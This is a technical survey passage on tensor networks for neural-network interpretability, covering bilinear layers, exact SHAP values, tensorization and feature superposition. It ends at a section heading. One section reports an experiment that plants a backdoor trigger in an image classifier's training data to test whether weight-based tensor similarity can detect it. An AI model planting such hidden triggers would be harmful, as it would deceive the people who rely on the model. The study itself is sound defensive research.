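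Jäger, Bieniasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entanglement is Half the Story* that bond dimension alone doesn't determine what a chain can learn, either. They compare ordinary tensor networks with those that obey the rules of quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can ignore qubits it no longer uses, which amounts to averaging over their values, or it can measure them and keep only the runs that give a chosen result, which is called post-selection. For example, suppose one class of input gives the results 01 and 11 equally often, while another gives 10 and 11 equally often. A result of 11 doesn't reveal the class, but if we discard those runs, the remaining half identify it with certainty. Ordinary tensor networks effectively post-select without limit, because their tensors don't have to preserve total probability.

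Jäger and colleagues varied the amount of post-selection in small chains. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, post-selection affected the results more than bond dimension did. On MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and two classes, a chain with bond dimension 10 reached 99.68% test accuracy with unrestricted post-selection and performed no better than chance without any. The chain without post-selection failed because its gradients vanished during training, so a good solution may still exist. These results show that two chains with the same limit on bond dimension can behave very differently, though the paper is about quantum machine learning and doesn't address interpretability.

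### Exact feature attributions

SHAP is a popular way to divide a prediction among its input features. If we reveal the features of one example in random order, while the hidden ones take typical values from background data, a feature's SHAP value is the average change in the expected output when we reveal it. With 50 features, the average covers 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) possible sets of already revealed features.

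Computing SHAP values exactly is NP-hard for neural networks in general. Marzouk and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is feasible for tensor trains. According to Valverde and colleagues' account of the proof, the time needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size when many processors work in parallel.

We can see why a chain helps in the simplest case, in which the background features are independent. Let f(x) = A₁(x₁) ⋯ Aₙ(xₙ), and let Āⱼ be the average of the matrix Aⱼ over the background data. If every feature appears at a random time between 0 and 1, and feature i appears at time t, then each of the others is already visible with probability t. This gives

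SHAPᵢ = ∫₀¹ B₁(t) ⋯ Bᵢ₋₁(t) [Aᵢ(xᵢ) − Āᵢ] Bᵢ₊₁(t) ⋯ Bₙ(t) dt

Bⱼ(t) = t Aⱼ(xⱼ) + (1 − t) Āⱼ

The integral can be computed without multiplying out the B's to list every set of visible features. The product is a polynomial in t of degree n − 1, so for 50 features its values at 25 well-chosen times give the exact integral. The matrices can be multiplied in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so a chain of 1,024 matrices takes ten rounds if there are enough processors.

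Exact attributions are useful because they remove the sampling error of the usual approximations, but they show little about how the model reaches its output. For the function that recognises 32-bit palindromes, with random bits as the background, every bit of any palindrome has a SHAP value of about 0.031, or 1/32. A function that accepts only that one palindrome, like a password check, gives the same values to four decimal places, even though it compares each bit with a stored value while the palindrome function compares bits in pairs.

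### Turning a whole network into one chain

Most work on tensorization replaces a network's layers one at a time. Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, instead build a single chain for the entire input-output function. Their algorithm never looks at the weights. It needs only a set of sample inputs, such as training images, and the network's answers to questions of its own:

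1. Choose N samples.
2. At each site, join the left part of every sample to the right part of every sample, with each possible value in between, and record the network's output for all these hybrids.
3. Arrange the outputs as a matrix, mix its columns at random, apply an SVD and keep at most r terms. This sets the bond dimension.
4. Solve a small set of linear equations for the site's tensor, so that it fits the matrices from step 3 for this site and the previous one.

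The algorithm treats the class label as one more site in the middle of the chain, and one pass is enough. For 144 two-valued pixels and 100 samples, it needs at most about 2.9 million outputs, whereas the full table has 2 × 10⁴³ rows.

So few outputs can be enough because a low-rank matrix contains a lot of repetition. If the rank is one, a single row and a single column determine everything else, as in a multiplication table:

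f(x, y) = f(x, b) f(a, y) / f(a, b)

For a matrix of rank r, r suitable rows and columns are enough to fill in the rest. If the true rank is higher, or the samples miss an important part of the input space, the filled-in values can be badly wrong.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues first tested the algorithm on functions that were already chains, with 100 or 200 sites and bond dimension 10. With 35 samples, it typically recovered them to within rounding error. They then converted image classifiers with two hidden layers of 500 and 200 units, using chains with a bond dimension of at most 10. One task was to tell vertical bars from horizontal stripes and the other was MNIST. For comparison, they ran cross interpolation, an older method that searches for the best rows and columns. These are the median results with 100 samples:

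| Task | Pixels | Relative error of the new method | Images classified differently from the network | The same for cross interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars or stripes | 144 | 0.40 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Bars or stripes | 256 | 0.45 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Bars or stripes | 400 | 0.51 | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| MNIST | 144 | 5.5 | 20.7% | 84.1% |

The original MNIST network was right about 98% of the time and the chains 75 to 80%, but the chains' outputs were further from the network's than these accuracies suggest. A chain that always outputs zero would have a relative error of 1, so an error of 5.5 means the outputs are mostly wrong even when the largest one belongs to the right class. We could learn very little about the network from entropies computed from such a chain.

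The largest of these image networks has about 300,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. A larger bond dimension might help, but it isn't guaranteed to. Raising the bond dimension with the number of samples fixed at 50 made the chain less accurate for another network, which classified voices as male or female from 500 frequencies. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suggest that small errors at each site build up along the chain.

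Further training on data can recover much of the lost accuracy. The voice network was right about 82% of the time. Its chains were right 70 to 75% of the time, rising to 78 to 80% after ten more rounds of training. But this training produces a new model of the data, which may reach its answers differently from the original network. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues say they care more about approximating the underlying distribution well than about copying the network faithfully. That is reasonable if the chain will replace the network (they also use its gauge freedom to hide traces of the training data), but someone who wants to explain the network needs a faithful copy.

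They demonstrate interpretability on the AKLT chain of magnetic atoms. The algorithm could query the amplitude of any arrangement of up to 500 spins but had no access to the tensors. It recovered the state exactly from 12 samples. Six samples were enough to compute a quantity whose sign shows whether the two half-turns commute when they act on the bond index, and the sign was correct even when the recovered state was not exact.

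This is an impressive example of reading something meaningful from a function one can only query. However, the amplitudes came from a known matrix product state with bond dimension 2, not from a trained network, and the researchers knew which symmetry to look for. The method might work on neural networks that physicists train to represent wave functions, where such symmetries are often known. Nobody has a similar list of properties to check for a classifier of digits or voices.

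### Bond indices as features

Converting layers to MPO form one at a time keeps the network's structure and introduces bond indices, which Hamreras, Singh and Orús hope to study as new internal features. They point out in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* that a layer in MPO form is equivalent to a stack of ordinary but sparse linear layers, one for each small tensor. The bond index carries information from one layer of the stack to the next, so one can record activations on it for any input, as with hidden units.

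A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs can be split into two sites of size 64 each. The first tensor replaces the first input digit with the first output digit and a bond index of size χ, while the second input digit passes through unchanged. The intermediate vector then has 64 × χ × 64 entries. For χ = 100, it has 409,600 entries for every token, a hundred times as many as the layer's input. The split layer has fewer weights than the original but far more activations to interpret.

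These activations aren't unique. Hamreras and colleagues note that one can rearrange the stack or change the gauge without changing what the layer computes. Ordinary hidden units have little of this freedom, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately and so singles out the individual units. Nothing similar singles out the individual values of a bond index. An SVD can order them by size, but the largest direction isn't necessarily the most meaningful.

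A position paper proposed this as a direction for research. Valverde and colleagues' April 2026 review covers several ways of interpreting tensor networks, but its discussion of explainability mentions no experiment that looks for features on the bonds of a converted layer. A first experiment could be to train a small network on a task with known internal variables, convert its layers, and check whether those variables are easier to identify from the bonds than from the original activations.

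### No agreed way to measure success

Liu and colleagues tested their reading of a trained chain by removing the low-entropy pixels and measuring the accuracy again, which could have shown the ranking to be wrong. Aizpurua and colleagues checked theirs by comparing the important features with what security analysts would expect, and Pomarico and colleagues compared their hubs with earlier research on the same disorders. Such agreement is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it a simpler method would also have achieved.

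Valverde and colleagues found no standard way to measure interpretability, but they still consider tensor networks strong candidates for fields such as healthcare, where transparency is a legal requirement. They warn that the guarantees gauge freedom gives for models built as tensor networks don't necessarily apply to neural networks converted into tensor networks afterwards. They say researchers often overlook this distinction.

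## Can deep networks be built as tensor networks that can be read from their weights?

Researchers can build a network from tensor operations from the start, instead of converting a finished network into a tensor network. The obstacle is the non-linear function in each layer. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If one feature contributes 3 to a hidden unit and another contributes −2, the unit outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The effect of each feature depends on all the others, so no fixed table of weights can list the effects separately.

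A square is easier to handle. Since (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², the coefficients 1, 2 and 1 describe the result for every input.

An ordinary transformer can also be written as a tensor, but only for one input at a time. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, TensorLens turns the entire model into a single tensor with four indices, for input position, input dimension, output position and output dimension. For a text of 1,024 tokens in the smallest GPT-2, this tensor would have about 6 × 10¹¹ entries, and each new text would need its own tensor.

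### Bilinear layers and bilinear attention

Many current language models use a layer called SwiGLU. It computes two linear maps of its input, passes one of them through a smooth non-linear function and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the smooth function:

g(x) = P [(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and P combines the hidden units into outputs. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using bilinear layers to study how a network constructs its features, which might avoid the need to list an enormous number of them.

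Multiplied out, output a of the layer is

gₐ(x) = Σ B(a, i, j) xᵢ xⱼ, with B(a, i, j) = Σ P(a, h) W(h, i) V(h, j)

where the first sum runs over i and j and the second over the hidden units h. B is a tensor with three indices, one for the output and two for two copies of the input. It doesn't change from input to input. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the average of B(a, i, j) and B(a, j, i) matters, so we can replace both entries with their average. Adding a constant 1 to the input vector lets the same tensor include linear and constant terms.

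For a single output, B is a symmetric matrix Q, and its eigenvectors give a simple description of what the layer computes. Suppose there are two inputs and one hidden unit, with W = (1, 0), V = (0, 1) and P = 1. The output is x₁x₂, and Q has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. This gives

x₁x₂ = ½ [(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½ [(x₁ − x₂)/√2]²

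If only one input is active, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both equal 1, the second square is zero and the output is 1. So for features that are either on or off, two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign indicate an AND gate.

The same works for any output direction. Each eigenvector v, with eigenvalue λ, separately adds λ(v·x)² to the layer's output in that direction. The eigenvectors are unique up to sign if no two eigenvalues are equal, so this description has almost none of a chain's gauge freedom.

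Attention needs a change too, because softmax isn't a polynomial. Bilinear attention computes two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores:

A(i, j) = (xᵢᵀ Q₁ᵀ K₁ xⱼ) (xᵢᵀ Q₂ᵀ K₂ xⱼ)

The output at position i is then a sum of linear maps of the vectors at the positions it can attend to, with position j weighted by A(i, j). This output is a polynomial of degree five, because the weight contributes four factors and the vector contributes one. The weights can be negative and needn't add up to one, so a single head could produce the alternating signs that the softmax head in Piotrowski and colleagues' experiment could not.

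### Reading a single layer

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) started by training networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST digits. Each digit has its own output direction and hence its own eigenvectors, which they displayed as images. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each in a slightly different place, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but roughly match strokes that would make the image a different digit.

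Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. When Pearce and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the leading eigenvectors were similar to those of the first network, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network has to determine whether an image resembles one particular "1" or its photographic negative. The original puzzle network wasn't bilinear, so they couldn't analyse it directly and instead trained a bilinear network on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target image. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. But the task suits the method unusually well, because a squared similarity to one image is exactly one eigenvector term.

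For language, they trained three transformers with 33 to 335 million parameters, using bilinear layers and ordinary attention. They took output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the activations, because layers in the middle of a transformer have no labelled outputs like the ten digits. The resulting description therefore depends on the activations as well as the weights.

One feature in the smallest model becomes active after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely when a negative one would otherwise follow. Its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair in the example above. On its own, a feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but together with a negation it activates mainly the positive one. The two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation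 of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only the cases where it is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

Across the three language models, an approximation with two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 for most features, again counting only active cases. The correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate test on the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error changed by only about a tenth.

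### Stacking the layers

If each layer multiplies two linear maps of its input, a network with L layers is a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. With three layers and an image of 1,024 pixels, the full tensor of coefficients has eight input indices and about 10²⁴ entries per class. The layers factor this tensor into a tree of small tensors, with identical tensors at each level. The tree's eight leaves are copies of the whole image.

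Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, use this tree to find out which directions between layers matter to the final output:

1. Starting from the input, split each layer into an orthonormal part and a remainder, and merge the remainder into the next layer.
2. Starting from the output, compute the singular values of the whole tensor at each connection between layers.
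3. At each connection, keep only the directions with the largest singular values.

The discarded weights bound the total error in the tensor, as they do when a matrix product state is truncated, but Dooms and colleagues have no such bound for the error in the training loss.

They tried this on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with a three-layer network that passes 256 numbers between layers. Discarding about 70% of the directions did not lower its accuracy of about 85%, and discarding 90% lowered it slightly. Applying an SVD to each layer separately would have missed this structure:

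| Connection | Effective dimension, each layer separately | Effective dimension, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Between the first and second | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Between the second and third | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After the third layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

An effective dimension counts directions, giving little weight to those with small singular values. Here the constant input dominates the count. Products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, so these layers are almost linear. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every connection.

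Because the first two layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. But a completely linear model classifies only 23% of the images correctly, so most of the network's accuracy depends on its nonlinear part. The researchers expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret because more of their interactions may span several layers.

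The method also needs much more memory for wide networks, because its memory use grows as the cube of the number of values passed between layers. It stores about 17 million numbers for 256 values and about 69 billion for 4,096.

### Comparing two networks without data

A person who has simplified a network needs to know whether the simplified version computes the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a way to check this from the weights. They start with the inner product of the two networks' tensors, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

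⟨A, B⟩ = Σ A(k, i₁, …, iₙ) B(k, i₁, …, iₙ)

Dividing by the norms of both tensors gives a number between −1 and 1, like the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

This number can be misleading for unsymmetrised tensors. If we swap W and V in the two-input example, the layer still computes x₁x₂, but its matrix changes from rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) to rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). No entry is non-zero in both matrices, so their similarity is 0. After symmetrising, both matrices have rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), so their similarity is 1.

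The same argument works for polynomials of any degree. Symmetrising spreads the coefficient of each product of inputs equally over all the orders in which the inputs could appear, so each polynomial corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor, and vice versa. Two networks therefore have a similarity of 1 only if one computes a positive multiple of the other's outputs. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the similarity, and neither does computing x₁x₂ with two units, as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

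Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then weight the entries so that the inner product equals the average product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, which are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance one. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, this average is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The functions x₁² and x₂² have no terms in common, so their plain similarity is zero. With Gaussian weighting it is 1/3, because both outputs are always positive and thus partly agree.

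For deep networks, writing out the full tensors is impossible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid it by working through both networks one layer at a time. After each layer they keep a matrix G, whose entry (a, b) is the inner product between the tensor for value a in one network and the tensor for value b in the other. At the input, G is the identity matrix. Each bilinear layer updates it to

G′ = P_A [(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)] P_Bᵀ

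The second product in the brackets comes from symmetrising. The sum of the diagonal entries of the last G is the inner product, up to a constant that cancels when we divide by the norms. The computation takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

However, this recursion symmetrises each layer separately, because exchanging inputs across the whole tree would destroy the structure that makes the recursion fast. As a result, a similarity of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low similarity doesn't prove that they differ. For example, suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and squares it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and multiplies them. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the first update gives G′ = 0, so their similarity is zero.

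### Four experiments

Three of the four experiments used networks with a single bilinear layer, which this problem doesn't affect. In the first, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on the SVHN digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. They then kept training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s so that the network would forget them, and put them back. Validation accuracy was 83 to 85% at the end of every stage.

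They compared the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9 across copies of the network saved at all stages. This part was similar in the copies saved before the network learned the digit and those saved after it forgot the digit. In both groups, it was nearly orthogonal to the same part in copies that could recognise a 9. Comparing the weight matrices directly, or the outputs on test images, gave a much weaker signal.

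The second experiment planted a backdoor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled them all as 9. The trained network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9s, while its test accuracy on clean images was 81%. They measured how clearly each method separated copies from before and after the change, by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them:

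| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices compared directly | 0.15 |
| Whole tensor | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs gave the strongest signal, but only to someone who already had the diamond trigger. An investigator could check the tensor for all ten digits without any images, but would need a clean copy of the network for comparison. A difference between the two wouldn't by itself reveal the trigger or show that the change was malicious.

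A backdoor in a deeper network could also be almost invisible in such an average. Suppose a network outputs +1 or −1 for every string of 32 bits, and someone flips the output for one string. Averaged over all strings, the similarity to the original is still about 0.9999999995. A quadratic layer can't be that selective, so the diamond was a comparatively easy trigger to detect.

In the third experiment, the network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, training on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these and only later got the remaining pairs right. Its tensor kept changing after its validation accuracy reached 100%, and settled near the end of the 100,000 training steps. The frequencies of the waves it uses to represent the numbers settled at about the same time, so the similarity tracked a change in the algorithm that accuracy didn't show.

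The fourth used a small language model made up of only two bilinear attention layers, with 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Among 101 saved copies, tensor similarity showed several distinct periods of training, while the other measures mostly separated only the earliest copies from the rest. The model's knowledge of short word sequences also changed throughout most of training, but the researchers didn't identify which changes in the model correspond to the periods. Because the model has two layers, some of the differences could also come from rearrangements that leave its function unchanged.

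Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers drawn from nine different distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, the correlation was only 0.61. Many weights then had no influence on the answer but still counted towards the similarity. The same could happen with language, because almost all combinations of tokens are nonsense and a model's behaviour on them matters less than its behaviour on text.

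### What the architecture costs

Removing the smooth function from SwiGLU reduces performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters and found that SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Dooms and colleagues claim "equal accuracy" for their image networks in their abstract, but these were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones at every depth from one to four layers.

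Existing models can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the smooth function from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on another 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The model kept its softmax attention, so as a whole it is not a tensor network.

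Replacing attention as well is harder. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models with about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Bilinear layers did about as well as SwiGLU. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, although its second set of queries and keys gave it about 10% more parameters. At the size of the smallest GPT-2, the bilinear versions were much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size. Riggs's overall estimate for bilinear attention ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

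This estimate assumes that both kinds of attention take the same time per step. In practice softmax was faster, because it had specialised code for graphics processors. Bilinear attention has an advantage on long texts, because rearranging its multiplications makes the work grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. If each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, this saves work on texts longer than 128² = 16,384 tokens. The rank of the bilinear attention matrix also cannot exceed 16,384, while a softmax matrix can have full rank at any length.

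In the comments on the post, Riggs and a reader discussed whether developers would adopt such models. The reader thought that if tensor networks are useful only as replacements for the leading models, researchers should first test how well they scale. Riggs doubts that developers would use them for those models if they scaled much worse, say by 50%, but puts interpretation first. Riggs thinks people might accept a less capable network for a specific task such as driving, where failures have serious consequences, but warns that training a network to be easy to interpret would reduce its performance further. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think tensor-based models would be useful as test beds even if nobody adopts them at scale.

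### Algebra or low entanglement?

None of this requires low entanglement between the parts of the input. In the chain-shaped classifiers of the previous section, each pixel is a site, but in a stack of bilinear layers each site is a copy of the entire image, so a cut between sites doesn't separate one part of the image from another. The small dimensions that Dooms and colleagues measured show how little information passes between layers, but not how strongly the top of an image interacts with the bottom.

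The function that recognises 32-bit palindromes shows how far apart the two can be. If the bits are +1 and −1, the first bilinear layer can compute

½ (1 + xᵢ x₃₃₋ᵢ)

for each of the 16 pairs, which is 1 if the two bits match and 0 if they don't. Four more layers multiply these values together in pairs until one is left. At most 16 numbers pass from one layer to the next, and anyone can read the procedure from the weights. Yet the function's table still has the maximum entropy at the middle cut.

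A better order of the bits would help a chain in this case, but the method also works where no order helps. For the earlier function of 50 bits with randomly joined pairs, the first layer can compute 1 − 2xᵢxⱼ for each of the roughly 612 joined pairs. This value is −1 if both bits are 1 and +1 otherwise, and ten more layers can multiply the results. The first layer's weights are a list of the joined pairs. Training probably wouldn't find these weights either, but they show that a network can be readable even if it needs a large bond dimension as a chain.

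A bilinear layer doesn't need to have low rank either. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) explains that B can be written from the layer's three matrices as a sum of products of three vectors, with one product for each hidden unit. In Pearce and colleagues' smallest language model, B has three indices of size 512, and the 2,048 hidden units are enough for B to have the maximum rank of 512 at every cut. Tensor similarity would work just as well for such a layer, since the recursion doesn't rely on low rank.

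Measurements from trained networks also suggest that rank and readability can vary separately. Adding random noise to the training images gave Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier cleaner eigenvectors, which no longer focused on stray pixels at the edge. According to their appendix, it also increased the number of important eigenvectors. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced that number but hardly changed what the eigenvectors looked like. (Their main text instead says that more noise lowers the rank, so this evidence isn't as clear as it could be.)

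Work on language model activations suggests the same conclusion. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that methods that rely only on low rank can miss much of the structure, because activations typically use all the available dimensions. A bilinear autoencoder describes activations with quadratic functions instead of single directions, so it can represent curved shapes. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that higher-rank shapes are common in language models and that one can still work out their geometry from the autoencoder's weights.

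The algebra splits a digit's score exactly into 512 eigenvector terms, but people can look at all the important ones only because the rank is low and a handful are enough. Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many of them matter, partly because eigenvectors must be at right angles to one another and meaningful features may not be.

Exact algebra is also of limited use if the result is too long. In the discussion of Riggs's post, a reader mentioned unpublished 2022 work in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different order. Riggs replied that this approach would also fail for tensor-based transformers, again because the number of polynomial terms grows exponentially.

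## Is packing many features into few dimensions a form of entanglement?

A network may represent far more features than its space has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another, as the singular vectors of a matrix are. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, a term also used in quantum physics. Superposition in this sense is different from entanglement, but physicists often mention the two words together, which may lead readers to expect a tensor network to separate crowded features. The difference affects what an SVD can find.

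### Adding spaces and multiplying them

A quantum superposition is a sum of states. A single spin with amplitude 1/√2 for both up and down is in a superposition, but it isn't entangled, because entanglement needs at least two parts. The joint state of those parts lies in the tensor product of their spaces, where dimensions multiply.

Features in a residual stream are vectors added up in one space. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is

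h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Feature superposition means that d is larger than the dimension m of the space, so that some of the w's have to overlap. Take three features that are either on or off. Stored like spins, they need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 dimensions, one for every combination. With a separate direction for each feature they need three, and with feature superposition two can be enough. (The transformers that stored five independent beliefs in about ten dimensions instead of 242 had also replaced a product of spaces by a sum.)

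One can still reshape h into a chain of digits and compute an entropy, but the result depends on the choice of coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, leaves the model unchanged. The paper counts the residual stream among the parts of a network without preferred coordinates. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0), read as two two-valued sites, is a product state with zero entropy. A rotation can turn it into (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2, which has the maximum entropy of log 2. The same rotation leaves every angle between feature directions unchanged, so this entropy can't measure how much the features overlap.

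Features can be statistically independent even when their directions overlap. If three features switch on and off independently, the table of probabilities for their eight combinations has zero entanglement entropy at every cut, whatever the angles between their directions.

### Three features in a plane

The simplest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120°:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

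The matrix with these columns has two singular values, both √1.5, or about 1.22. The SVD correctly gives a rank of two, but there are three features. Because the singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane can be the singular directions, and at most one of them can line up with a feature.

Giving the features unequal variances removes this ambiguity but doesn't help much. Suppose the features vary independently, with variances in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The first singular direction of the activations is then 15° from feature 1, the second is 15° from the line through feature 3, and both are 45° from feature 2. Anyone who took these singular directions for features would roughly recover features 1 and 3 but miss feature 2, which has the second-largest variance.

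All three features can still be read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this example with a simple decoder, which takes the inner product of h with each wᵢ and replaces negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, so the decoder's output is exactly right. If two features are active with equal strength, it outputs half the correct strength for each. If all three are equally active, they cancel and h is zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

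Rank counts how many numbers can vary independently, which is also how many a linear decoder could read exactly. The third feature is readable only because the decoder is non-linear and some combinations are rare.

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Suppose each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are on at once for only 0.03% of inputs. If we give two features their own dimensions and ignore the third, the average squared error is 0.01. If we instead represent all three with directions at 120° to each other, the error is about 0.00015, about 66 times smaller. Ignoring one feature is better, though, if the features are on more than about 46% of the time. Many features of text are sparse, meaning they are rarely on, since most words have nothing to do with chemistry or any particular person.

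Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed that training produces such arrangements. Interpretability researchers had already suggested the idea to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and it is close to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. But no one had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. Elhage's team trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they arranged all five in a pentagon.

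However, neurons with several meanings aren't proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular features by 45° makes two neurons respond to both, although the features remain perpendicular.

In high dimensions there is far more room. If we pick directions at random, we can have about

e^(mε²/4)

of them in m dimensions without any two overlapping by more than ε. For the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and ε = 0.2, this is about 2,200, and doubling the number of dimensions raises it to 4.7 million. The growth is exponential, but it depends heavily on how much overlap the network can tolerate. For ε = 0.1 and 768 dimensions the formula gives only 7, which is worse than using perpendicular directions.

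Small overlaps also add up when many features are active at once. If up to k features can be active, a single linear map that reads every combination correctly needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k², according to Shi and colleagues. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of each activation vector can work with a width roughly proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

### How language models arrange their features

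In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for the same thing in full-sized language models. They started with a version of the toy model in which some features are much more common than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With strong decay, the model kept only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the others occurred. With little or negative decay, it kept nearly all of them at overlapping angles. Its loss then fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlaps between directions also shrink as 1/m.

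One study of real models treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the token's row in the output matrix as that feature's direction. In four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

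The overlaps alone are weak evidence. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the rows have to overlap, and random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The loss is more informative, but wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in those layers also contributes to the loss. They didn't examine features inside the network.

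Some features inside the network lie on curves rather than along single directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text this way, with the average activations for different counts lying on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. The model needs the count to know when to start a new line. Ten learned directions, two or three active at a time, are enough to reproduce about 150 points on the curve closely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar spiral in Gemma 3 4B, but much later in the network.

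Other quantities have other shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) recovered the positions of stars and other objects on the celestial sphere from a few leading directions in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. The typical error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees in all but one model. The shape can also depend on the task. According to *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025), dates form a circle when the question is about the date itself, but separate clusters when it is about the season or temperature.

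We therefore can't infer the number of features from the rank, which can be lower or higher. Three features can have rank two, and a single feature, such as a character count, can have rank six.

### Does truncation remove rare features?

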